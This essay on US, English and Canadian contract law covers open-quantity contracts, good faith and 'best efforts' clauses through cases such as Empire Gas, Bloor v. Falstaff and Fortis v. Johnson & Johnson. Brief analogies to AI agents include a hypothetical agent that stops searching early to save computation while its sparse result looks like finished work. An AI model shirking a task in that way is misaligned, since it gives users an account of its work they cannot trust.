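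A fixed multiple would also be easy to exploit. If the law let every buyer take up to twice its estimate, the wire factory with an estimate of 1,500 coils could order 3,000 whenever the market price rose above $10, whether or not its business had changed. At a market price of $20, the extra 1,500 coils would be worth $15,000 more than the factory paid. The supplier would have to plan for deliveries of up to twice every estimate.

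The disadvantage is that neither side knows the limit when an order arrives. Hess had to decide how much oil to send in May 1970, and the Appellate Division did not confirm that its decision was correct until August 1977. If Hess had guessed wrong, it would have owed damages on every barrel it withheld. The court accepted its offer of the estimate plus 10%, but did not say how much more an honest buyer could have demanded. *Philadelphia Corp. v. Niagara*, a later New York case about contracts to sell electricity, leaves the limit similarly uncertain. The court held that the estimates in those contracts were not absolute maximums, but that the sellers could not increase their output beyond what the parties reasonably expected, "as quantified by the stated estimates".

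*Open Quantity Contracts* (2009), a post on the Marquette Law Faculty Blog, argues that courts decide many such cases by "amorphous" standards of good faith, which makes the outcomes unpredictable and may impose duties the parties never considered. The post describes law professor Shelley Smith's proposal to amend section 2-306(1) so that courts use a uniform standard to decide when the party who sets the quantity has acted in bad faith. Companies can also reduce the uncertainty by writing a maximum into the contract. Hess proposed one in October 1970, but by then the utility had no reason to agree.

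### Whether the buyer has already paid for the choice

The economist and law professor Victor Goldberg thinks courts shouldn't add these limits at all. In *Desperately Seeking Consideration* (2007), he argues that a buyer with an open quantity holds a valuable option to adjust its orders as circumstances change, and that the seller can charge for it. Suppose the wire supplier sees a one in ten chance that the market price will reach $20 and that the factory will then order 1,000 extra coils. The supplier would lose $10 in revenue on each of those coils, so the option costs it $1,000 on average, which it can add to its price. If a court later refuses the factory the extra coils, the factory has paid for something it doesn't get.

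Goldberg calls good faith a "blunt instrument" because courts use it to protect a seller without asking whether the seller would have paid for that protection. Companies can protect the seller more precisely by tying the price to an index, setting a minimum quantity, or including a take-or-pay clause, under which the buyer pays for a certain amount even if it takes less. They usually also tie the quantity to the needs of a particular plant, which can use only so much. In *Discretion in Long-Term Open Quantity Contracts* (2002), Goldberg accuses courts of rewriting some contracts as though the buyer had promised never to run its plant at full capacity. On this view, Orange and Rockland's natural ceiling was the amount of oil its Lovett plant could burn.

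This argument works only if the original price covered the larger quantity, and little in *Orange and Rockland* suggests that it did. The estimates left out unpredictable power sales, so a seller who relied on them had no obvious reason to charge for half a million barrels that the utility would burn to supply other companies. The estimates were also part of the contract, so a court that gives them some weight is enforcing something the parties wrote, though perhaps more strictly than they intended.

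Even careful drafting can fail. Gulf and Eastern used a price index, one of the tools that Goldberg recommends, but it stopped tracking the market when the government introduced price controls that the court called completely without precedent. The aluminum producer Alcoa had a similar experience, which the law professor Stewart Macaulay described in *Transactional Economics* (Gergen, Goldberg and colleagues, 2007), a published panel discussion of Goldberg's book. Alcoa agreed to convert raw material into aluminum for the manufacturer Essex, without limiting the quantity to what Essex needed. When energy and aluminum prices rose, Essex paid 36 cents a pound for metal and resold it at 73 cents. Macaulay didn't think Alcoa had considered this risk, and pointed out that section 2-306 would have prevented the resale if the companies had written a requirements contract. He also accepted Goldberg's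 criticism of the judge, who rewrote the price formula on faulty assumptions, and noted that leaving Alcoa with its bad bargain would have given other companies a strong reason to plan better.

*A Defense of Judicial Reconstruction of Contracts* (Gergen, 1995) is the fullest defense of court intervention. Gergen argues that unexpected events sometimes stop contracts from working as intended. When that happens, a court can adjust the contract without overriding the parties' choice, because they never made one. Gergen proposes two principles for such cases.

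The first principle would stop a party from profiting by an action that costs the two sides together much more than it gains them. A fixed price can encourage such actions. Suppose the factory pays $10 for a coil of wire with a market price of $20 and turns it into fencing that brings in $14 after its other costs. The factory gains $4, but the supplier loses the extra $10 it could have charged someone else, so together they are $6 worse off. The factory would not have made the fencing if it had to pay the market price for wire. The second principle relieves a party of a large and unexpected loss if the other side ends up no worse off than it would have been without the contract. Hess's offer seems to pass this test, because the utility still received its estimated quantity at $2.14 and bought the rest at the price it would have paid without a contract.

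Gergen conceded that the economic case for these principles was inconclusive and thought fairness was probably a better justification. At the 2007 panel, he called the efficiency argument "a wash" at best, but doubted that judges could resist doing what seemed fair, even under stricter rules. In *Economics as Context for Contract Law*, Geis (2008) found Goldberg's criticism of individual decisions convincing but thought it left unclear what rules lawmakers should adopt instead.

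Goldberg's criticism seems strongest when the contract names only a plant and gives no estimate. The judge then has little basis for finding an order too large except the buyer's motives and any history between the parties. The criticism is weaker against the proportion test in a case like *Orange and Rockland*, where the buyer itself supplied the estimate.

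## Setting a floor: when a party orders little or nothing

If the market price of wire falls to $5 a coil, the factory would instead like to order as few coils at $10 as possible. But if it has promised to buy all its wire from this supplier, it can't switch to the cheaper wire. It can only avoid paying $10 by using less wire, which means selling less fencing or making it from something else. The factory has no similar limit on how much it orders when the price rises, since it can resell any coils it doesn't use.

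The supplier's position differs too. A buyer can keep increasing an order but can't reduce it below zero, and the supplier can sell the leftover coils to someone else, even if only for $5. Most American courts apply the proportion test in section 2-306 to orders that are too large, but for small orders they ask only whether the buyer acted in good faith. It is less clear what good faith requires of a factory that orders nothing.

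### The bakery that ordered nothing

Judge Richard Posner had to answer that question for a fleet of delivery trucks in *Empire Gas Corporation v. American Bakeries Company* (1988). Empire Gas sold propane and supplied converters that let gasoline vehicles run on it. When gasoline prices rose sharply in 1979 and 1980, American Bakeries, which had more than 3,000 vehicles, became interested in switching to propane, which was a third to a half cheaper.

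Empire Gas first offered its standard contract, which set a minimum number of conversions each month and required the customer to buy all the propane for the converted vehicles for eight years. American Bakeries refused it. The contract they signed in April 1980 lasted four years and covered about 3,000 converters at $750 each, "more or less depending upon requirements of Buyer". American Bakeries agreed to buy propane only from Empire Gas wherever Empire Gas had supplied the equipment, as long as the price stayed reasonably competitive.

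American Bakeries decided, apparently within days, not to convert its fleet. It never ordered a converter or any propane from Empire Gas, and never gave a reason. Empire Gas sued, and a jury awarded it $3,254,963 in lost profits. The jury put American Bakeries' requirements at 2,242 converters, about three-quarters of the estimate. The award came to roughly $1,450 per converter, nearly twice the price of one, because most of the lost profit was on the propane the trucks would have burned over the four years.

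The trial judge had read section 2-306 to the jury without explaining it, and told the lawyers that if the section was ambiguous, "well, that is too bad". Posner held that this was an error. Jurors who took the section literally could hardly have found for American Bakeries, because an order of zero is plainly disproportionate to 3,000.

### Why the proportion test covers only excess

The literal reading has some support, since section 2-306 does not distinguish between ordering too much and ordering too little, and the drafters' description of an estimate as a center suggests a limit on both sides. But another comment, in the set printed by the D.C. Council, permits good-faith variations from past requirements even if the buyer stops ordering altogether. Posner saw no reason why a buyer should lose this freedom just because the contract includes an estimate. He added, as a "tiny verbal point",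 that the section limits what a buyer may demand, and "demand" is an odd word for taking less.

Posner argued mainly from the purpose of the proportion test. A buyer who orders extra goods to resell when the price rises competes with its own supplier. The parties would not have wanted that, but it isn't clearly dishonest, so the drafters had a reason to forbid it expressly. Posner found no sign that they were equally worried about a buyer who takes less and does not buy elsewhere. He therefore treated the test as an explanation of good faith and not as a separate requirement. This conflicts with *Orange and Rockland*, where the New York court held that the test limits even an honest buyer.

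A floor based on the estimate would also be a heavy burden. A buyer would have to go through with the project behind the estimate, even if it stopped making sense, unless something serious enough happened to excuse the buyer from the contract altogether. Posner thought this was too much to infer from an estimate once the companies agreed that they had a requirements contract. If they hadn't agreed on that, he saw a strong argument that American Bakeries had simply promised to buy about 3,000 converters. It had told Empire Gas that it planned to convert the whole fleet, and it had asked for the words "more or less" in case its count was off.

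Owings (1994), in *Output Contracts and the Unreasonably Disproportionate Clause of § 2-306*, collects other arguments for the difference. One, from a 1932 article by Havighurst and Berman, is that a party who cuts its quantity usually gives up sales of its own, so both sides lose and the party is less tempted to cut. Owings replies that cutting production can increase profits when the last units cost more to make than they bring in. He thinks the wording of section 2-306 calls for a proportion test for both increases and decreases, but that courts would do better to use good faith alone, since a test strong enough to deal with a suspiciously small order should also be able to deal with a suspiciously large one.

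That criticism works for a buyer who over-orders to exploit the price, but less well for honest increases. Owings describes a 1917 case in which a company had promised to sell all its cinder, a by-product of refining sulfur. The First World War raised the demand for sulfur, the refinery produced much more cinder, and the court made the buyer take all of it. Because the refinery had an excellent reason for the increase, a good-faith test could not help the buyer, but a proportion test might have. Owings would rely instead on frustration of purpose, a doctrine that excuses a party when an event that both sides assumed would not happen defeats the point of the contract. Courts have rarely used it for open-quantity contracts.

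### What a buyer needs besides exclusivity

American Bakeries argued that it could reduce its order to zero as long as it did not buy converters elsewhere and was not trying to hurt Empire Gas. Posner rejected this standard as too lenient because it would make a requirements contract little more than an option to buy at a fixed price. Illinois law, which governed the contract, had long required more than that. In a 1920 Illinois case, a company that switched from coal to electricity without explaining why still had to pay for the coal it had promised to buy. A promise not to buy coal elsewhere would not have protected the seller, because the buyer had switched to electricity. A similar promise did little for Empire Gas, since American Bakeries could go on burning gasoline.

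Posner also rejected the opposite extreme, under which a buyer could not go far below the estimate except in dire circumstances. Under his rule, a buyer may order less, or nothing, if it has a business reason independent of the contract's terms and of its relationship with the seller. For example, if people had bought less bread and American Bakeries had got rid of its trucks, it would not have needed converters. But it could not back out merely because it had second thoughts about the deal.

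The 1939 cement case that the drafters cite shows how large an acceptable reduction can be. A cement company had agreed to buy all the gas it required for 15 years. After seven years its boiler wore out, and the company replaced it with more modern equipment that cut its need for gas by 80%. The court accepted the change as genuine, and Posner agreed that making the company replace a worn-out plant with an obsolete one would have been unreasonable.

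Posner left unclear how pressing a buyer's reason must be when it falls somewhere between a whim and a worn-out boiler. He found remarkably little authority on the question and took this as a good sign, because companies that deal with each other regularly have a strong incentive to settle such disagreements themselves. That may be too optimistic, since companies can also settle because neither can predict what a court would do.

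Posner didn't need a more exact rule to decide the appeal. Empire Gas had shown that American Bakeries still had its trucks and could afford to convert them. American Bakeries referred only vaguely to "budget problems", and at the appeal hearing its lawyer could only hint at a change of management. Posner concluded that no reasonable jury could have found that American Bakeries acted in good faith, so the trial judge's error had made no difference. The court upheld the $3,254,963 award. It struck out another $581,916 in interest because nobody could have calculated the loss when American Bakeries broke the contract.

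Judge Kanne agreed that good faith governs small orders but dissented from the result. Neither company had produced any real evidence of honesty or dishonesty, and Kanne did not think that American Bakeries' trucks and money proved bad faith. If the seller has to prove bad faith, Empire Gas had failed to do so. Kanne preferred to presume bad faith when a buyer cuts its orders drastically, and to require the buyer to rebut that presumption. But nobody had told American Bakeries about that rule at the trial, so Kanne would have ordered a new trial under either rule.

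The presumption makes sense because usually only the buyer knows why it changed its mind. Kanne's objection to applying it after the trial is harder to answer, but a second trial might well have ended the same way, because American Bakeries had no better explanation on appeal.

### Bread crumbs and railroad salvage

Sellers who promise their whole output can fall short too. Cooke (1975), in *Feld v. Henry S. Levy & Sons, Inc*, considered a Brooklyn bakery that had agreed to sell the Crushed Toast Company all the bread crumbs its factory produced. The bakery made the crumbs by grinding and toasting stale or misshapen loaves, and from June 1968 it sold Crushed Toast more than 250 tons. It stopped the following May, calling the operation "very uneconomical", and offered to start again if the price rose from 6 cents a pound to 7, an increase worth about $5,000 on 250 tons. Crushed Toast refused.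 The bakery dismantled the oven, used the space for a computer room, and sold the raw materials to makers of animal food.

The bakery argued that it had promised to sell whatever crumbs it made, not to make any. Cooke accepted that a seller may end production in good faith, but this bakery was still baking bread and had only dropped a sideline. The contract also let either side cancel on six months' notice. Until the bakery cancelled, it had to go on making crumbs even at no profit. It could stop earlier only if continuing would cause losses that were "more than trivial", such as losses that put the whole business in danger. The court had no figures for the cost of the crumbs or the income from animal food, so it refused to give judgment to either side without a trial.

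The drafters' comment seems stricter about losses. It suggests that a buyer might be allowed to shut down a plant for lack of orders but not "merely to curtail losses". The comment is about requirements contracts, and it doesn't address how large the losses are. Cooke's test depends on their size, so it requires much more detailed evidence about the seller's accounts.

Judge Torruella (1993), in *Atlantic Track & Turnout Company v. Perini Corporation*, dealt with a seller whose output depended on someone else. The seller, Perini, was a contractor rebuilding 13 miles of railroad for the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority. In June 1988 Atlantic Track ordered "all available" salvage from the project, with estimates of the quantities. That August the authority suspended the work of digging out the stone under the track, and in September it canceled that work for lack of money, which reduced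 the value of Perini's contract by 52%. Perini asked for better terms to finish the rest, the authority refused, and the two agreed to end the project. Atlantic Track had received about 15% of the estimated salvage.

The court followed Posner's reading and extended it to output contracts, so delivering 15% did not by itself breach the contract. One of Posner's arguments fits a seller badly. Section 2-306 covers quantities "tendered or demanded". A buyer who wants less is hardly demanding anything, but a seller who delivers 15% has tendered a small quantity. Torruella relied instead on what the parties were likely to want. A seller who negotiates an open quantity probably does not mean to commit to inefficient production just to match an estimate.

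The remaining question was whether Perini had acted in good faith. Atlantic Track argued that Perini had asked the authority for too much money and had not made a reasonable attempt to finish the job, but it offered no evidence for this. It also offered no evidence of why Perini had agreed to end the project, and the court held that against Atlantic Track. In *Empire Gas*, a similar lack of evidence counted against American Bakeries, the company that had cut its order. The results are easier to reconcile than the reasoning, because everyone knew that the authority had run out of money, whereas nothing outside American Bakeries seemed to have changed.

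Similarly, if an AI agent told to "collect sources" returns three when the user expected thirty, the user can't tell from the number alone whether the agent did its job. It may have searched properly and found that only three exist, or it may have stopped early to save computation.

### Good faith as a test of reasons

All these decisions depend on why a party chose its quantity, but they don't give a general account of which reasons are acceptable. Posner called good faith "a chameleon". The law professor Robert Summers had argued in 1968 that judges should not look for a general definition. He thought "good faith" has no meaning of its own and serves to exclude various kinds of bad faith. He suggested asking what conduct a judge who uses the phrase means to rule out. His examples of bad faith included abusing one's bargaining position to force up an agreed price, which is close to what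 Crushed Toast accused the bakery of doing.

Posner's opinion partly follows this method. He listed conduct that would clearly have been in bad faith, such as buying converters from someone else, making them, or cutting orders to harm Empire Gas. American Bakeries had converted 229 vehicles with another company's equipment, but the record did not show whether it did so during the contract. Nothing else it did was on the list. Summers also counted the arbitrary use of a power to end a contract as bad faith, and one could describe the bakery's decision that way. But Posner and Kanne disagreed about whether an unexplained decision is arbitrary. Summers's approach describes well how judges talk, but it helps little with a new kind of case.

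Burton (1980) gives a more definite test in *Breach of Contract and the Common Law Duty to Perform in Good Faith*. Each party gives up some opportunities when it signs a contract, and Burton argued that a party acts in bad faith if it uses its discretion under the contract to take back one of them. When the wire factory signed, it gave up the chance to buy cheaper wire elsewhere. It takes that chance back if the price falls to $5 and it cuts its orders so that it can buy from a competitor, but not if it cuts them because nobody wants fencing.

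To apply Burton's test to American Bakeries, a court has to decide what the company gave up in April 1980. It certainly gave up the chance to buy converters from other suppliers. If it also gave up the choice to keep its trucks on gasoline and spend the money on something else, then its change of mind was in bad faith. Posner thought so, writing that Empire Gas had not agreed to lose its sales merely because new managers preferred another investment. But American Bakeries had turned down a contract with a monthly minimum, which suggests it wanted to keep some freedom not to convert. Burton's test identifies the right question, but the answer depends on how one reads the contract and the negotiations.

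The Supreme Court of Canada applied a related test, based on purpose, in *Wastech Services Ltd. v. Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District* (2021). Wastech hauled waste for the district under a 20-year contract. It earned more for taking waste to a distant landfill than to nearby sites, and the district had "absolute discretion" over where the waste went. The contract set a target profit for Wastech of 11% of revenue but did not guarantee it. In 2011 the district sent about 31% less waste to the distant landfill than in 2010 and about 36% more to a nearby one. Wastech's profit was 4%, even after the district paid it part of the shortfall. Wastech claimed $2,888,162.

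An arbitrator found for Wastech because Metro's decision had made the target impossible to reach that year. The Canadian courts set the award aside. The Supreme Court held that a party breaches its duty of good faith when it uses a discretion in a way unconnected to the purposes for which the contract granted it. The party does not have to put the other side's interests ahead of its own. If the other side loses everything it hoped to gain, that may be evidence of an improper purpose, but it doesn't prove a breach by itself. The contract gave Metro its discretion so that it could run the system efficiently and cheaply, and Metro had used it for that purpose. The parties had also foreseen this risk during 18 months of negotiations and chosen not to provide for it. Three of the nine judges wrote separately, agreeing that purpose was the right focus but stressing that courts must find it in the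 parties' own bargain.

The Supreme Court of Canada was more cautious about examining motives than Cooke, who called for "close scrutiny" of them in *Feld*. It warned against using good faith as a pretext for examining motive in general, and would ask only whether a decision falls within the range that the contract's purpose allows. Posner similarly argues in *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker* that courts should give terms such as "good faith" a practical economic meaning, not a moral one. He had described the *Empire Gas* contract in much the same way, as a division of risk in which the seller accepts the risk that changes in the buyer's business will make the contract unduly costly to continue, and the buyer accepts the risk of less urgent changes.

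Under the Canadian test, the *Empire Gas* result depends on why the contract let the quantity vary. Posner read the negotiations to mean that the words "more or less" were there to correct a miscount of the trucks. If so, canceling the whole conversion had nothing to do with their purpose. But American Bakeries could point out that it and Empire Gas, like Wastech and Metro, had considered a firmer commitment and left it out. This argument would have had a better chance if American Bakeries had also shown what its decision was meant to achieve, as Metro did with evidence that it was trying to save landfill space and money. Without such evidence, a judge could not compare the company's reason with the purpose of the clause, and would have to decide, as Posner and Kanne did, which side should lose when nobody explains the decision.

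## Judging how much effort a promise requires

A company can have an honest business reason for selling very little and still break its contract, if it also promised to try. Suppose the wire factory agrees to use "best efforts" to sell a new kind of fencing that its supplier invented, and to pay the supplier half of what the fencing brings in. The supplier's income now depends on how hard the factory tries to sell it. The duty of good faith concerns the factory's reasons, so it would stop the factory from neglecting the fencing out of spite. The effort clause also requires the factory to work actively at selling the fencing, and a court may have to decide how much effort is enough.

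### Promising to try

In the best-known American case, the contract left out the promise of effort. The fashion designer Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsements on other people's products and to market her own designs, for at least a year from April 1915, in return for half the profits. She then endorsed fabrics, dresses and hats without telling Wood and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that they had no contract because he had never promised to do anything.

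In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), Judge Cardozo held that the agreement implied a promise by Wood to use reasonable efforts, though it did not state one. Lady Duff-Gordon's only payment was half the profits from Wood's work, so if he could do nothing, she might get nothing in return for giving up a year of her own business. The agreement also said that Wood had an organization suited to the job and required him to report his receipts every month. Three of the seven judges dissented. The Code now automatically adds a similar promise to exclusive deals in goods, but it uses the term "best efforts" instead of Cardozo's "reasonable efforts".

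Wood would have kept this promise if he had worked hard and every manufacturer had turned him down. The *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (UNIDROIT, 2016), model rules that companies can choose to adopt, also distinguish a duty to make an effort from a duty to achieve a result. Under article 5.1.4, a party with a duty to achieve a specific result has to achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts has to do what "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would do. So a specialist has to work as well as other specialists would.

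It isn't always obvious which kind of promise someone has made, and one contract can contain both. Article 5.1.5 of the UNIDROIT rules lists four things to consider: the wording, the price and other terms, how risky the result normally is, and how far the other party can influence the performance. A carrier who charges a fixed fee to move a crate across town has probably promised that the crate will arrive. Wood's position was different because nobody could be sure that manufacturers would pay for an endorsement, and Lady Duff-Gordon could block any deal by refusing to approve it.

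Instructions to an AI agent vary in the same way. "Find the 2019 annual report" requires a result, whereas "see what you can find on this company" requires only an attempt. An agent that treats the second instruction as requiring a result may keep looking for documents that don't exist.

### The brewer that put profit first

In 1972 the brewer Falstaff bought the brands of Ballantine, a declining New Jersey brewery, for $4 million plus 50 cents on every barrel Falstaff sold over the next six years. It promised to use its best efforts to "promote and maintain a high volume of sales". The previous owner had lost $15.5 million on the beer in 33 months while spending heavily on advertising, and Falstaff said it lost another $22 million on the brands by June 1975. By then Falstaff was struggling to pay its staff.

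Paul Kalmanovitz, a businessman with 40 years in brewing, took control of Falstaff that spring, invested millions of dollars and cut costs. Ballantine's advertising budget fell from $1 million a year to $115,000. Falstaff closed four of its six retail distribution centers, including one that supplied small shops and bars around New York. It chose a New York distributor that owned a competing brand, passed up an offer from Guinness-Harp to distribute the beer in the city, and stopped setting goals for its salesmen. It also stopped bribing large customers, and the trial judge reduced the damages to account for the sales lost as a result. By 1976 Ballantine's sales were 46% below their 1974 level, while sales for all brewers outside the top 15 had fallen 13%. Falstaff made a profit of $8.7 million that year.

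Judge Friendly (1979), in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation*, upheld the trial judge's finding that Falstaff had broken its promise. Falstaff could sacrifice as many sales of its own brands as it liked to increase profit, but it did not have that freedom with Ballantine, because the royalty was part of the price it had agreed to pay for the Ballantine brands and it had also promised a high volume. Treating Ballantine as well as its own beer would not necessarily have been enough to keep the promise. The evidence suggested that Falstaff "simply didn't care about Ballantine's volume" as long as its overall profit improved.

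Falstaff did not have to ruin itself, however. The trial judge had written in a footnote that financial hardship was no excuse for breaking a contract, even to the point of bankruptcy. Friendly read the decision more mildly, and agreed that the clause did not require Falstaff to "spend itself into bankruptcy". Falstaff wanted a lower limit, and relied on the case about the bread crumbs, where the bakery could have stopped production early if continuing meant more than trivial losses. Friendly replied that once Falstaff was out of danger, it at least had to explore ways of slowing the decline that didn't involve substantial losses. He did not say where the duty ended between a trivial loss and a substantial one.

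### How far is far enough

Two law professors, Charles Goetz and Robert Scott, proposed a more exact measure in *Principles of Relational Contracts* (1981). They took "best efforts" to mean the level of effort that maximizes the parties' joint gain, which is what a single company would choose if it owned both sides of the deal.

Suppose a promoter can run up to four advertising campaigns, one after another. Each costs the promoter 40, and the promoter keeps half of the revenue. Later campaigns bring in less because the easiest customers have already bought the product.

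| Campaign | Cost | Yield | Change in joint gain | Promoter's half | Change in promoter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 200 | +160 | 100 | +60 |
| Second | 40 | 100 | +60 | 50 | +10 |
| Third | 40 | 60 | +20 | 30 | −10 |
| Fourth | 40 | 30 | −10 | 15 | −25 |

A promoter who considers only its own profit stops after two campaigns, earning 70. The joint gain is highest after three, at 240. A promoter who had to make "every possible effort" would run all four, and the joint gain would drop to 230. In general, if the promoter keeps a share s of the yield, its own profit is highest if it stops when s times the extra yield from another campaign no longer covers the extra cost. The joint gain keeps rising until the whole extra yield no longer covers that cost. Whenever s is less than 1, the promoter therefore has a reason to stop too early, which an effort clause is meant to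 correct.

The third campaign costs the promoter 10 but earns the product's owner another 30. When they signed, the owner could have offered better terms in return for this campaign, and both would have gained. They could not have made a similar bargain over the fourth, which costs the promoter 25 and earns the owner only 15. This makes the idea of proportionate effort fairly precise. The promoter has to count the owner's benefit as if it were its own, but it doesn't have to spend more than the total benefit. An AI agent's successive searches usually have falling returns too, and a later section discusses rules for when to stop searching.

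The measure doesn't account for ruin, so courts need a separate limit. If the promoter kept only a quarter of the yield, three campaigns would still be best for the two parties together, but the promoter would pay 120 to receive 90. A sensible promoter would refuse those terms unless it also received some payment in advance. Falstaff's position was a little like that promoter's, since it had already paid $4 million for brands that then lost money.

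Falstaff might not have lost under Goetz and Scott's test. Ballantine's sales in 1977 were 518,899 barrels, 63% below 1974, which implies 1974 sales of about 1.4 million. At a royalty of 50 cents a barrel, the drop cost the seller about $440,000 a year, though some of the drop would have happened anyway because small brewers were losing customers to the national brands. Falstaff saved twice that amount each year on advertising alone. Unless the lost sales would have been quite profitable, the cuts probably left the two parties better off in total. Some of Falstaff's other choices are harder to defend on these grounds. Accepting the Guinness-Harp offer, for example, might have sold more beer at little cost.

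Friendly did not need to make this calculation because the clause required a "high volume" of sales as well as best efforts, and his opinion emphasized the word "high". A seller can bargain for more effort than the joint gain would justify. Goetz and Scott's measure is therefore most useful as a default rule for contracts that mention best efforts but give no further guidance.

### Whether the choice of words matters

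English contracts tend to promise either "best endeavours" or "reasonable endeavours", and judges have tried to explain the difference. *Rhodia International Holdings v Huntsman International* (2007) concerned the sale of a chemicals business, in which the companies had to use reasonable endeavours to get an energy supplier to accept the buyer as its new customer. The judge, Julian Flaux, thought that a party who owes best endeavours probably has to try every reasonable course of action, while a party who owes reasonable endeavours probably has to try only one. A party who owes only reasonable endeavours does not normally have to sacrifice its own commercial interests, but if the contract lists a particular step, the party has to take it even if doing so harms those interests.

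On this approach, a promoter who owed reasonable endeavours might be able to stop after one good campaign, while one who owed best endeavours would have to run every reasonable campaign. Goetz and Scott's measure would require three of the four campaigns, but the English courts have not adopted it.

The Court of Appeal faced the harder question of whether a party must lose money to keep its promise in *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012). The airport had promised to use its best endeavours to promote the budget airline's services for 15 years, but the contract did not mention opening hours. The airport handled Jet2's early and late flights at a loss for about four years, then announced in 2010 that it would stop. The court decided for Jet2 by two votes to one. Lord Justice Moore-Bick held that how far a party can protect its own finances depends on the particular contract. Early and late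 flights were essential to a low-cost airline, so the airport had to accept some losses to allow them. Moore-Bick doubted that the airport would have to keep losing money if it became clear that Jet2 could never run the services profitably.

Lord Justice Lewison, dissenting, objected that the contract gave no standard for deciding how long the airport had to stay open or how large a loss it had to accept. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commercial Division update enforcement of best efforts clauses* describes a similar disagreement in New York, where some courts enforce a best efforts clause only if it includes objective criteria and others enforce it without them. The majority's answer in *Jet2* seems better, because four years of early and late flights were good evidence of what the parties had expected.

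American deal lawyers use a longer list of phrases. A committee of the American Bar Association ranked them from most to least demanding as "best efforts", "reasonable best efforts", "reasonable efforts", "commercially reasonable efforts" and "good faith efforts". Delaware courts, which hear many of the largest merger disputes, have been reluctant to follow this ranking. In *Williams Companies v. Energy Transfer Equity* (2017), one party to a failed pipeline merger had promised "commercially reasonable efforts" for one task and "reasonable best efforts" for another. The Delaware Supreme Court held that both phrases require a party to take all reasonable steps. In *Akorn v. Fresenius Kabi* (2018), Vice Chancellor Laster found little support for the lawyers' ranking in the case law and followed *Williams*.

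In Delaware, "commercially reasonable efforts" may require about as much as "best endeavours" does in England. The Delaware approach avoids arguments about which extra step separates one phrase from the next, which probably nobody could settle. But a company that negotiated hard for a weaker phrase may gain nothing from it. Companies that care about the difference can define the phrase in the contract.

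### Johnson & Johnson's surgical robots

When Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019, it paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. Eight of these were clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Johnson & Johnson had to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain. The contract defined those efforts as the company's usual practice for its own "priority" medical devices with similar potential at a similar stage.

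The law firm Fried Frank calls this an "inward-facing" obligation in its *M&A/PE Quarterly, September 2024*, because the baseline is the buyer's own conduct. An outward-facing clause compares the buyer with other companies in its industry. Johnson & Johnson had only one suitable device of its own for comparison, an orthopedic robot called Velys.

Within days of buying Auris, Johnson & Johnson set Auris's main robot, iPlatform, against a robot from its own Verb project. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to prepare for the contest, which involved much harder operations than the first milestone required. iPlatform won, but Johnson & Johnson then combined the two projects even though it expected a year's delay. It also dropped the plan to get a simple version cleared first and stopped paying bonuses for the milestones in the contract. It had not put Velys through anything similar.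 In September 2024, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery found in *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson* that the company had broken its promise.

To calculate damages, Will multiplied each missed payment by the parties' pre-merger estimate of the chance of earning it. The first iPlatform milestone had a $400 million payment and a 75% chance, which came to $300 million. Five others had payments of $150 million each and an 80% chance, which added $600 million. Damages for a fraud involving another Auris robot, plus interest, brought the award to just over $1 billion.

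On appeal, Johnson & Johnson argued that ten factors the contract allowed it to consider, including profitability and competition, justified each of its decisions. Justice LeGrow (2026) rejected this argument in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. The company could use the factors to choose among reasonable routes to the milestones, but not to put other business goals first, because that would have made the promise of priority treatment meaningless. The company still had some freedom, as its handling of the other robot, Monarch, shows. After a patient died in a study, the company tried to persuade the FDA that it did not need new trials. It failed and missed the deadline, but both courts accepted the attempt as commercially reasonable.

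The Delaware Supreme Court reversed one part of the award, which reduced it by $300 million. The milestones required 510(k) clearance, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. After the merger, the FDA decided that a robot like iPlatform would first need a different approval, called De Novo. Will had treated De Novo approval as good enough for the first milestone. LeGrow refused to fill the gap this way, because the parties could have foreseen the change and had named only 510(k). But Johnson & Johnson still had to seek De Novo approval as a step toward the later milestones, which remained open to 510(k) clearance. The effort clause therefore covered a step that the contract never mentioned, because the later milestones depended on it.

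The final judgment, in January 2026, was for about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former shareholders.

Goetz and Scott's test seems to give the same result here. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot project was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figures still included full payment of the milestones. The combination looked better after accounting for what would happen to those payments. Avoiding a payment only moves money from the sellers to the buyer, so it doesn't increase the joint gain.

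### Proving how hard someone tried

Such frank internal documents are rare, and finding these took a great deal of work. The parties in *Fortis* produced more than 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses for 78 days before the trial, at which 32 witnesses gave evidence. Results are easier to observe but can mislead. The Monarch team missed its deadline despite a reasonable attempt, and a brewer can lose customers however hard it tries.

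Comparisons help separate effort from luck. To estimate what Ballantine would have sold, the trial judge used the combined sales of Rheingold and Schaefer, two other cheap beers sold mainly in the northeast. Friendly accepted this but acknowledged it might overcompensate the seller, since Falstaff did not have to do everything those brewers did. Schaefer, for example, may have kept up its sales only by losing a lot of money.

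A court can also shift the burden of proof. Ballantine's side did not have to identify the steps that Falstaff should have taken. Once it had shown Falstaff's indifference, Falstaff had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without a financial disaster. Like the presumption that Judge Kanne preferred in *Empire Gas*, this puts the burden on the party with the information. But it can be harsh, since proving that no useful step existed is difficult.

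Kornhauser and Macleod (2005) suggest reading best-efforts clauses as terms about control. In a construction contract, the customer can order changes after work begins, and other terms keep the customer from abusing that power. If a best-efforts clause works similarly, a court could look at what the owner asked for and whether the promoter did it, which is easier to check than how hard the promoter tried. This approach would have helped little in *Fortis*, where the sellers had handed over control of the company.

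### Why expensive contracts stay vague

Even with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, companies may promise "best efforts" instead of specifying exactly what they have to do. Victor Goldberg, whom *Collaborative Intent* quotes, calls best efforts "placeholder language" for obligations that the parties can't quite define. Scott and Triantis explain in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* that vague terms cost less to draft than precise ones but can make a later lawsuit more expensive. Since most contracts never reach a court, vague terms can be cheaper overall.

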